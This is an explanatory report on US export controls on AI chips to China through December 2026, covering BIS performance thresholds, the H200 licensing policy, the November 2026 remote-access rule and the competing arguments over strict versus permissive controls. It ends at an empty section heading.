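# Strict and permissive export controls on AI chips: effects on China's technology and on global innovation

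## What the United States restricts, and how the rules have changed

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods to certain foreign buyers or require a licence for it. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's supply of AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. BIS cites national security as its reason. In the preamble to its newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it says a rival with enough computing power could pursue better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, among other things.

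The policy has changed direction several times. The Biden administration tightened the controls from 2022 until January 2025. The Trump administration then shelved one rule, blocked sales of a weak chip before allowing them again, and made it possible to sell a much stronger one. In November 2026, it imposed the first general limits on renting chips abroad.

### Chips, memory and machines

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, and nearly all of that work is multiplication. An AI chip does many thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Nvidia's H100, first shipped in 2022, has become the usual standard for comparing chips. Analysts add up different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e),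 where one H100e is the theoretical processing power of one H100.

A rough calculation shows why leading models need so many chips. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a real training run might get 40% of that. Over 90 days, one chip then performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a size that the largest runs have passed, would occupy some 32,000 H100s for that time. Serving the finished model to users takes more chips. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reported that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are now outgrowing single data centres. At this scale, a suitcase of smuggled chips is of little use to a company training a leading model, but a rented data centre could be useful.

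BIS regulates finished AI chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking equipment under separate provisions. Stacks of HBM sit beside the processor in most leading AI chips and supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Factories need very specialised equipment to make both the processors and the memory. A limit on finished chips cuts what Chinese companies can buy this year, and its effect fades soon after the government lifts it. Limits on HBM and equipment hold back the chips that China could make for itself, so they may take years to show their full effect.

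Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over many foreign goods made with American technology or software, so US export controls can apply to a chip made in Taiwan. Without this rule, the United States could block very few AI chip sales to foreign customers, since most of those chips never pass through the country.

### How BIS measures a chip

To decide which chips are too powerful to sell freely, BIS relies mainly on a figure called total processing performance (TPP):

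TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers processed

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Most AI chips do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so a chip gets roughly the same score at either length, and its maker gains nothing by choosing which one to report. The count excludes the extra speed that manufacturers advertise for tables of numbers with many zeros.

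Two Nvidia chips matter most in the dispute. The H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, does 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 296 × 8 gives a TPP of 2,368. The H200 does 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832. Since October 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell China any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H200 is more than three times over that line. A second, lower band starts at 2,400 for most chips, and sellers in that band must notify BIS first. The H20 misses it by 32 points, which is no accident, since Nvidia designed the chip after BIS had published the numbers. (A third test catches chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they pack enough performance into each square millimetre. The H20 passes under that one too.)

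| Chip | TPP | H100e | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 1.3 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 2.3 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) gives a similar factor of six. But TPP measures only arithmetic performance. When a model generates text, the limit is often memory bandwidth (how much data moves in and out of memory per second), and the H20 has more of it than the H100. An H20 is therefore equivalent to well over 0.15 of an H100 for running models, and totals in H100e understate the capacity of a stock of H20s for this work. BIS's January 2026 rule accounts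 for this by setting separate limits for TPP and memory bandwidth.

### From the first rule to the H200

BIS issued the first rule, which covered advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and 600 gigabytes a second in the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the same processing power as its restricted chips but slower links. They were legal to sell in China for about a year.

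In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the link-speed test, which ended sales of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips to China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made this change, and a companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered equipment. A third rule of the same date added more Chinese firms to the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which sellers may supply US technology only with a licence. Nvidia responded to the new chip limits with the H20.

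The next large change, published on 5 December 2024, concerned what China could build. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time and extended the limits on equipment. Chinese chip designers could no longer count on buying the best foreign memory to use with Chinese processors.

On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a much more ambitious scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have sorted countries into tiers, with licences and quotas for those that were neither close allies nor adversaries, and it added a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace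 it, but it did not write a replacement for a year and a half. Over that period, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), billions of dollars of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use.

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which amounted to a ban. By August it had agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue, but by then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. On 8 December President Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%.

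BIS put that announcement into law on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 still needs a licence, but officials no longer start from a presumption of denial, under which they would refuse an application unless the applicant gave them a strong reason not to. They now judge each case on its merits, provided that the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Those limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X and well below those of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

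The seller must also meet several conditions. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to American customers. The exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers. The Chinese customer must screen its own users, and the application must name any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. Tang and Tran cite estimates that the cap would let in just under a million H200s. Because the cap depends on American sales of the same product, it will hardly rise once American buyers have moved on to newer chips.

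The government collects the 25% as an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The favourable review applies only to chips exported from the United States, and a chip sent directly from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces the presumption of denial. TSMC's chips must therefore travel from Taiwan to America, where they incur the tariff and go through the laboratory, before crossing the Pacific again. In *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the law firm Baker McKenzie interprets the tariff and the licence policy as parts of one arrangement.

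BIS had long required licences for chips sold to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, including for their own data centres in places such as Singapore. It kept stricter rules for these foreign sites, so for most of 2026 a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s at home than in Singapore. Chinese companies could, however, legally rent chips instead of buying them.

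### The rule of November 2026

Renting chips was legal because BIS did not consider selling computing power over a network to be an export. It took this position in an advisory opinion of January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could use thousands of them in Malaysia, as long as someone else owned them. Companies such as the Singapore-based Megaspeed sold this kind of access, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

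BIS responded with a rule released on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the term. Both terms refer to the same goods. To see how the rule works, suppose a Malaysian cloud company wants to buy 2,000 H200s and rent them out.

Anyone shipping advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whoever the final user is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion to China too high in those countries. However, if the buyer is headquartered in the United States or has an American parent company, the exporter only has to file reports.

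A seller also needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP in total. Our Malaysian firm's 2,000 chips would total about 32 million TPP (2,000 × 15,832), so it could rent out a little over a third of them to Chinese customers before reaching the limit. This part of the rule applies in every foreign country, and the exemption for American companies in the five countries does not cover it. BIS will decide applications case by case.

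Later changes in customers count as well. If the company replaces its Japanese customers with Chinese ones after a year, it needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. A data centre that was already serving Chinese companies above the limit before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Customers running commercial recommender systems, the software with which online shops and social media companies choose what to show people, are exempt throughout because BIS sees no comparable security threat in them. The exemption looks hard to police, since the same chips can switch between running a recommender and training a language model.

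Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s or 330 of the newer B200s, a small fraction of the 32,000 chips in the calculation above. A low threshold makes it harder to evade the rule by splitting up a job. Nine months earlier, Tang and Tran reported a warning from specialists that a customer could divide one large job among ten or so clusters, each too small to attract notice. BIS has partly dealt with this by adding together "linked data centers", which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes as sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Renting 700 H200s from each of many unconnected operators still appears to be lawful. This would be an awkward way to train a large model but a workable way to run one for users.

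Data centres inside the United States seem to be another gap, because the new control applies only to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. The House of Representatives has passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority over this kind of cloud computing.

Two other parts of the rule have drawn less attention. The first affects Chinese chip designers who have their products made abroad. Contract manufacturers such as TSMC must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has now removed some of the ways they could do so. The second formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, although Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

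In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. If McGuire is right, new personnel could quickly change the policy again.

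### Where matters stand in December 2026

The January policy remains in force alongside the November rule, so Chinese companies may still buy H200s under licence. Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Nvidia, the largest seller, has stopped supplying them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive after Jensen Huang's resignation that month, told investors on 17 November that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's own restrictions on H200 imports may have contributed as much as US policy.

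No chip rule seems to have followed the November one by early December. *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries* (Gonzalez, 2026), dated 3 December, still treated the November rule as current news. BIS is taking comments on that rule until 19 January 2027 and could revise it afterwards. A September 2025 measure that would extend Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed firms has been on hold for a year, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolongs the suspension only to 10 January 2027.

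### From strict to permissive

Strict controls deny China advanced AI chips by every route: direct purchase, diversion through other countries, and rental abroad. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the November rule by saying that the most advanced American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Permissive controls let China buy chips at or somewhat behind the leading generation, with or without a licence. Since 2022, American policy has fallen between these two extremes. Even the October 2023 rules, which were strict by most standards, allowed sales of the H20 and did not restrict rental.

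Most proposals fall between strict and permissive, partly because a government can be strict about some things and permissive about others. One popular combination is to sell China older chips while refusing it chipmaking equipment. Supporters expect Chinese companies to keep buying American products as long as they can, and to lack the machines to make good substitutes if the sales ever stop. A government can define "older" by a fixed level of performance, as BIS did in January 2026, or by one that rises so that China always stays a set distance behind. As chips improve, a fixed limit that looks generous today will look strict in three years. A government can also cap the quantity sold, as the 50% rule does.

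A less familiar middle position is to rent chips to Chinese companies rather than sell them. Once an H200 is in China, American officials can do little to find out who uses it, whereas a cloud company meters its customers' use and can cut them off the same day. Members of the working group behind Tang and Tran's memo discussed a tiered version, with tight screening for the newest chips and easier access to older ones. That version would nearly reverse the rules of early 2026, when a Chinese company needed a licence to own an H200 but not to rent a better chip.

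Tang and Tran also complain that Washington has never settled whether it wants to cap China's AI capability, slow its growth, or merely influence the conditions under which it grows. The complaint seems fair, and the choice of goal affects how one judges everything else. For example, a sale that delays Huawei's progress by a year but speeds up a Chinese AI laboratory by six months succeeds by one of those standards and fails by another.

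## The case that selling chips strengthens China without benefit to the United States

Supporters of strict controls tend to want the United States to hold as large a lead in computing power as it can, and they judge a chip sale by whether it narrows that lead. They care less about Huawei's progress than about the total number of good chips in Chinese data centres, whoever made them.

Opponents of the sales argue that computing power is the one ingredient of AI in which the United States is far ahead, and that China is short of it, so every chip sold adds to what China has. They say nobody can keep the chips away from the Chinese military. They also say Beijing will replace American chips as soon as it can, whatever Washington does, so the sales give the United States no lasting influence. Finally, they argue that because AI chips are scarce worldwide, each one sold to China is one that another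 buyer does not get. Some of these claims have much better support than others.

### Computing power as the American advantage

Chris McGuire makes the first claim most plainly in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which he wrote in December 2025, a week after President Trump announced the H200 sales. McGuire, the former State Department official who commented on the November rule, is now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank. In his view, China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, and trails badly only in AI chips. He adds that the computing power used in leading training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country whose supply grows slowly soon falls behind.

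David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, made the same argument to a Senate committee in June in *AI and the American Dream* (2026). He called computing power "China's principal chokepoint" and noted that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all described a shortage of advanced chips as their main constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", which the Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* quotes as proof that the controls work. Executives who want the controls lifted have some reason to exaggerate, but their complaints are consistent with a forecast by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, that Huawei's total output in 2026 will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

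The shortage determines whether an American chip adds to China's supply or replaces a Chinese one. Suppose Chinese companies want two million chips and Huawei can make one million. If Nvidia sells them half a million, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China ends up with half a million more chips. Imported chips start to reduce Huawei's sales only when Chinese factories come close to meeting demand.

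The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, applies this reasoning to the H100 and H200 in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The report compares the computing power that each country would gain from chips made in 2026. It estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China, depending on how much American companies use the 4-bit mode of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. This mode is faster but less exact than 8-bit calculation, the lowest precision available on the H200 and Huawei's chips of the time. If American companies made little use of it, unlimited H200 sales would cut the American lead from 21-fold to between 4.0 and 1.3 (1.2 in the report's summary). If they used it heavily, the lead would fall from 49-fold to between 6.7 and 2.1. The 1.3 and 2.1 figures assume very heavy Chinese buying, with up to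 $15 billion in government subsidies.

The institute also answered the common defence that the H200 is an old chip. At the end of 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI chip clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the H200's generation. A Chinese laboratory could match an American training cluster by buying more H200s, at roughly 50% extra cost. This argument has weakened somewhat, because Nvidia's Rubin chips put the H200 two generations behind by the end of 2026, but a buyer with enough money and electricity can still make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

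### Three million chips, or 890,000

Estimates of China's gain depend mostly on how many chips it is assumed to buy. McGuire assumed three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, he defended the first figure as broadly in line with China's 20–25% share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. He estimated that three million H200s would be about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produces in the year. To avoid overstating the effect, he assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026, well above most forecasts at the time. Even so, China would acquire more computing power in 2026 than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029. Split evenly among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips would let each company build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

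McGuire wrote before BIS set its 50% cap, which rules out anything close to three million chips. The second scenario, from *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, applies the cap and uses a limit of about 890,000 chips. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calculated that limit from past sales. Nvidia had sold about two million H200s worldwide, and AMD had sold MI325Xs with computing power equal to another 97,000 H200s. If 85% went to American users, half of that share is about 890,000. The Institute for Progress assumed an American share of 75% and got 787,500 H200s, with an upper limit of about a million for both chips together, so the estimates of the cap are fairly close.

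IAPS calculated that sales at the cap would raise China's total processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline. It added that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as the American company xAI had in its large Colossus 2 data centre in March.

The 250% figure depends on how many chips China would make itself. If 890,000 chips raise the total by 250%, the original total must be about 356,000 (890,000 ÷ 2.5). That is close to CNAS's estimate that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. CNAS averaged two forecasts, the lower of which assumed that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit Huawei to 300,000 chips. CNAS warned that output could be much higher if China got around the shortage. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million Huawei chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, partly because Huawei designed half of them to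 use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity.

An H200 counts as one H100e, so 890,000 of them almost exactly match Huawei's output for the year. On Epoch AI's figures, sales at the cap would therefore roughly double China's new supply, whereas a 250% rise would more than triple it. The table shows both scenarios, using Epoch AI's estimate of 23 million H100e for Nvidia's output.

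| H200s sold to China in 2026 | Share of Huawei's output | Share of Nvidia's output | Nvidia's output as a multiple of Huawei's output plus the H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 26 |
| 890,000 (IAPS) | 101% | 3.9% | 13 |
| 3 million (McGuire) | 341% | 13% | 5.9 |

By this rough measure, sales at the cap would halve the American lead, which would still be large. The measure leaves out smuggled and rented chips and every company except Nvidia and Huawei. It also compares annual supply rather than installed stock. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's installed stock at about 2.8 million H100e, and another 890,000 would increase that by about a third.

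On the other hand, H100e probably understates what Chinese companies would gain. The H200 moves data in and out of memory three times as fast as the version of the Ascend 950 that makes up half of Huawei's output, and Nvidia's software lets customers get more out of each chip. A doubling measured in H100e would therefore be rather more than a doubling in practice. Sales at the cap seem likely to matter a good deal to China, though less than the widely repeated 250% figure suggests.

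### Keeping the chips from the military

BIS bars military users from the licensed H200s. Supporters of denying these sales think the screening BIS requires cannot keep military users out, and they are persuasive on this narrow point. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* points out that the H200 has no "kill-switch", and that the threat to stop future sales means little to a company that has already bought all the chips it needs. CNAS suggests that chips could report their location, which might reveal that someone had moved them to a military site, but this would not catch a military user who connects to them over the internet.

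Chips sold to Chinese companies could end up serving China's military. CFR's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* reports that the Pentagon lists Tencent, one of the ten buyers Washington approved, as a "Chinese Military Company". Chinese law also requires companies to help the military and security services, so a cloud company could hardly refuse such a request by citing an American licence.

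In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology distinguishes two ways China's military could benefit from the chips. It can acquire them, usually through middlemen, or adopt a model that a civilian company trained on them. Bresnick notes that DeepSeek appears repeatedly in military procurement documents. The second route seems more serious for export policy because it doesn't violate the ban on military access to the chips. A company can train a model on its licensed H200s for ordinary customers, and the military can then run it on other hardware.

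Bresnick also acknowledges that the controls can do little here. Some military uses, such as recognising objects in images, do not need advanced chips, and many of the military's requests are for small sums. A buyer who needs a few hundred chips can probably smuggle them whatever the licensing policy is. He recommends that American planners treat export controls as "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time".

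### Whether sales buy influence

Supporters of chip sales usually reply that the sales keep China dependent on American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive for most of the period, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Sales can create this dependence because most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and a team that has done so for years finds it expensive to switch.

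Janet Egan of CNAS argues in Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* that dependence on American chips does not last. She compares a chip to a generator, since the manufacturer cannot control what it powers once it is running, and the customer can later replace it with another make. She cites Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both began with Nvidia's chips and moved most of their work to other hardware without any government telling them to. These examples show that a determined company can leave Nvidia's CUDA software. But both companies could get large numbers of good alternative chips from Google and Amazon. Chinese developers do not yet have an equivalent supply from Huawei, so they may stay dependent for longer than Egan's comparison suggests.

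Other writers put more weight on Beijing's intentions. Feith observes that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to provoke it, and that its drive for self-reliance in chips predates the controls. Bresnick describes Beijing's policy as a portfolio in which companies use American chips for the hardest work while the state pays for domestic replacements. Beijing has told data centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. The Institute for Progress expects such requirements to guarantee Huawei a market whether or not Nvidia sells to China. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of the Chinese debate over the H200, reports that many Chinese commentators see imported chips as useful but too easy for Washington to cut off.

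If all this is right, selling chips gives China computing power now and does nothing to slow its own industry. But the claim that China cannot make enough chips is in some tension with the claim that it will replace American ones regardless. They can both be true for a few years, but the more chips Huawei can make, the more likely each Nvidia sale is to take a customer from it, and the weaker the claim that sales only add to China's total computing power. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, one of McGuire's colleagues at CFR, also complicates the case. She opposed the H200 decision and wrote that China "buys today to learn today", yet she blamed Washington's habit of imposing and then relaxing controls for speeding up China's efforts at self-reliance.

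Selling chips to China could also help Chinese companies compete in other countries. McGuire found no large AI chip cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated, which he attributed to the chip shortage in China. Even if BIS keeps H200s out of Chinese-owned data centres abroad, using H200s in Shanghai could free Huawei's chips for data centres in Malaysia or Brazil that would compete with American cloud companies. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* argues that American companies selling AI models and applications would also face stronger Chinese competitors. For the same reason, Feith thinks Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is the wrong measure of success.

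### Chips lost to other buyers

The January rule requires exporters to promise that their sales to China will not leave fewer chips for American buyers. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) finds that whether an exporter could honestly make that promise depends on when the chips were made.

In late 2025 Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock that few customers wanted. Worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as buyers moved to Blackwell. The institute found only weak evidence that selling this stock to China would deprive other buyers of chips. It did not rule this out, because Chinese customers were reportedly paying about $27,000 a chip and some American companies might have bought at that price.

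Making new H200s uses memory that could go into B200s. An H200 has six memory stacks and a B200 has eight of the same kind, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would supply 75,000 B200s. A B200 does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H200 does 1,979 trillion. For each new H200 that goes to China, other buyers therefore lose up to 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion operations a second, about 1.7 times what China gains. This upper limit assumes that memory makers cannot raise their output at all.

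Chip suppliers were close to their limits in early 2026. The three big memory makers had already sold their output for the year, and TSMC's chief executive had said demand for its advanced capacity was about three times what the company could supply. In March, while Nvidia waited for Beijing to approve imports of the H200, it reportedly moved factory capacity from that chip to its next generation of chips for American customers. The move is fairly direct evidence that chips for China and chips for American customers compete for the same capacity.

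The displacement argument is therefore weak for the first 700,000 chips, which would fill nearly four-fifths of the cap, but strong after that. Displacement also makes McGuire's scenario of selling China three million H200s hard to believe, because Nvidia would have had to build about 2.3 million new ones in place of up to 1.7 million B200s. The Institute for Progress itself thought Nvidia unlikely to go that far, because it probably earns more from the same silicon when it makes Blackwells.

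Scarcity also weakens the commercial case for selling newly made chips to China. A company that can sell everything it makes gains little from an extra customer, except perhaps higher prices. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) suggested that Chinese demand could let Nvidia raise prices enough to cover the government's 25% charge, so that customers would pay it. IAPS estimated that the charge would bring in at most $6.75 billion, or 0.13% of annual federal tax revenue. The unsold stock is again the exception. At $27,000 each, 700,000 H200s would bring in about $19 billion, much of which Nvidia might not have earned elsewhere. This revenue weakens the claim that sales bring no benefit at all, though most who make that claim argue that the money is too little for what China gets in return.

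### Whether China would buy that many

The main objection to both scenarios is that they assume sales at or near the cap, but actual sales were far smaller. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). At $27,000 each, the $2.4 billion that Nvidia took in during the quarter to October, before it stopped shipping, would have bought around 90,000 chips, about a tenth of the cap. Brookings' *Ball game’s over* (2026) attributes the low sales to Beijing, which had not let Chinese companies buy the chips Washington had approved. If Beijing turns the chips away, replacing a permissive rule with a strict one would prevent little harm.

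Supporters of denial can reply that American restraint did not keep sales low. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips. If all ten approved buyers had that allowance, Washington had licensed about a million chips, slightly more than most estimates of the cap. Under such a policy, Beijing decides how much computing power China gets from America and can change that decision whenever it wants.

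The United States could also loosen its limits. CFR warned that applying the same 50% formula to Blackwell chips in 2027 could allow the sale of 2.5 million of them and raise the computing power China installs that year by over 1,000%. This is speculative, since nobody has made that decision and the administration has so far refused to sell Blackwells to China. CNAS, which opposes the sales, concedes that the American lead would keep widening if the cap stayed where it is and American computing power tripled each year. The level of the next limit may therefore matter more than the January rule.

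The reply is reasonable as a point about risk, but it doesn't explain why Beijing held back chips that Chinese companies wanted if China is so short of computing power. McGuire considered Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get something better. That was plausible in December 2025, when Trump had just offered the H200, but became less so as Beijing went on restricting the H200 as well. Feith suggested in June that some officials may want Chinese laboratories to rely on Huawei, while others may be waiting for Blackwells or already getting better chips through smuggling, foreign purchases and rental. If China was already getting better chips in these ways, refusing to sell the H200 would have achieved little without closing those routes first.

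## The case that strict controls speed up decoupling and harm innovation

Critics oppose strict controls for different reasons. Nvidia and the officials who backed the H200 sales mainly want Chinese developers to keep using American technology. Paul Triolo, a longtime analyst of China's technology industry, thinks the controls gave Chinese suppliers the customers and political support they had lacked. Other critics object to decoupling itself (the separation of American and Chinese supply chains, technical standards and research) because they think both countries learn less when they stop working together. These arguments depend on different facts and don't all support the same policy.

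### Keeping Chinese developers on CUDA

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made the commercial argument against strict controls for years. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), he described a loop in which more people using Nvidia's chips leads more developers to write programs for them, the programs improve, and more people buy the chips. The difficulty of moving away from CUDA keeps the loop going. The same loop could work for Huawei. A Chinese developer who cannot get an Nvidia chip writes for a Huawei one and helps find the faults in its software, which makes the chip more attractive to the next developer.

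Huang expects the effects to spread well beyond China. Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, which anyone can download and run. He told Patel in April that if developers tune those models for Huawei's chips, customers in the Middle East and the developing world will find that the models run best on Huawei's hardware and will buy it. He said it would be "a horrible outcome" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. Cao and Ji (2026) report in *China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice* that six days later DeepSeek announced it was moving to those chips. By then, Washington had allowed H200 sales for three months and Beijing was keeping the chips out, so American policy was not the only cause.

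Opponents of strict controls also point to lost revenue. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, and by October 2025 he was saying that Nvidia's share of it had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Ma (2025), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*. Matthew Eitel of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argued in 2024 that such losses deprive American companies of the revenue they need to stay ahead. Meanwhile, without its strongest competitor in its home market, Huawei can grow large enough to export. Huang said in May that it was already doing so, in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (2026).

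Huang doesn't ask for an end to all limits. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but Americans should get the newest chips first, and more of them than anyone else.

Officials adopted much of this reasoning. As White House AI adviser, David Sacks defended the H20 sales as a way to keep Huawei from taking more of the world market (Bloomberg Law, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025). That December, he said the H200 decision would also take customers from Huawei by selling China "lagging" chips (Transport Topics, *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*). Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Huang largely persuaded President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Even Treasury Secretary Scott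 Bessent, who had pressed Lutnick to act against Megaspeed, said on 20 November that sales of older chips needed no further restriction.

The officials may have overestimated Huawei. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, which draws on a Bloomberg report, they expected Huawei to be able to make a few million Ascend 910C chips in 2026. That looks high compared with Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million Huawei AI chips of all kinds. The House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to Lutnick that companies in Taiwan and South Korea had made the 910C's critical parts, so the chip is weak evidence of what China can produce alone.

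A bigger difficulty is how many chips the plan would take. As long as China is short of chips, a modest quota of H200s takes little business from Huawei. Sales large enough to leave Huawei's chips unsold would also give China the most computing power. According to Tom's Hardware, officials considered flooding the market to "overwhelm" Huawei but settled on something in between. By 11 May BIS had approved about 880,000 H200s and AMD equivalents for companies with Chinese ties, roughly a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). If they had all arrived, they would have helped Chinese laboratories considerably but probably been too few to hurt Huawei. They might still have kept some developers working in CUDA, which seems the better argument for a quota.

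### What supporters of controls reply to Nvidia

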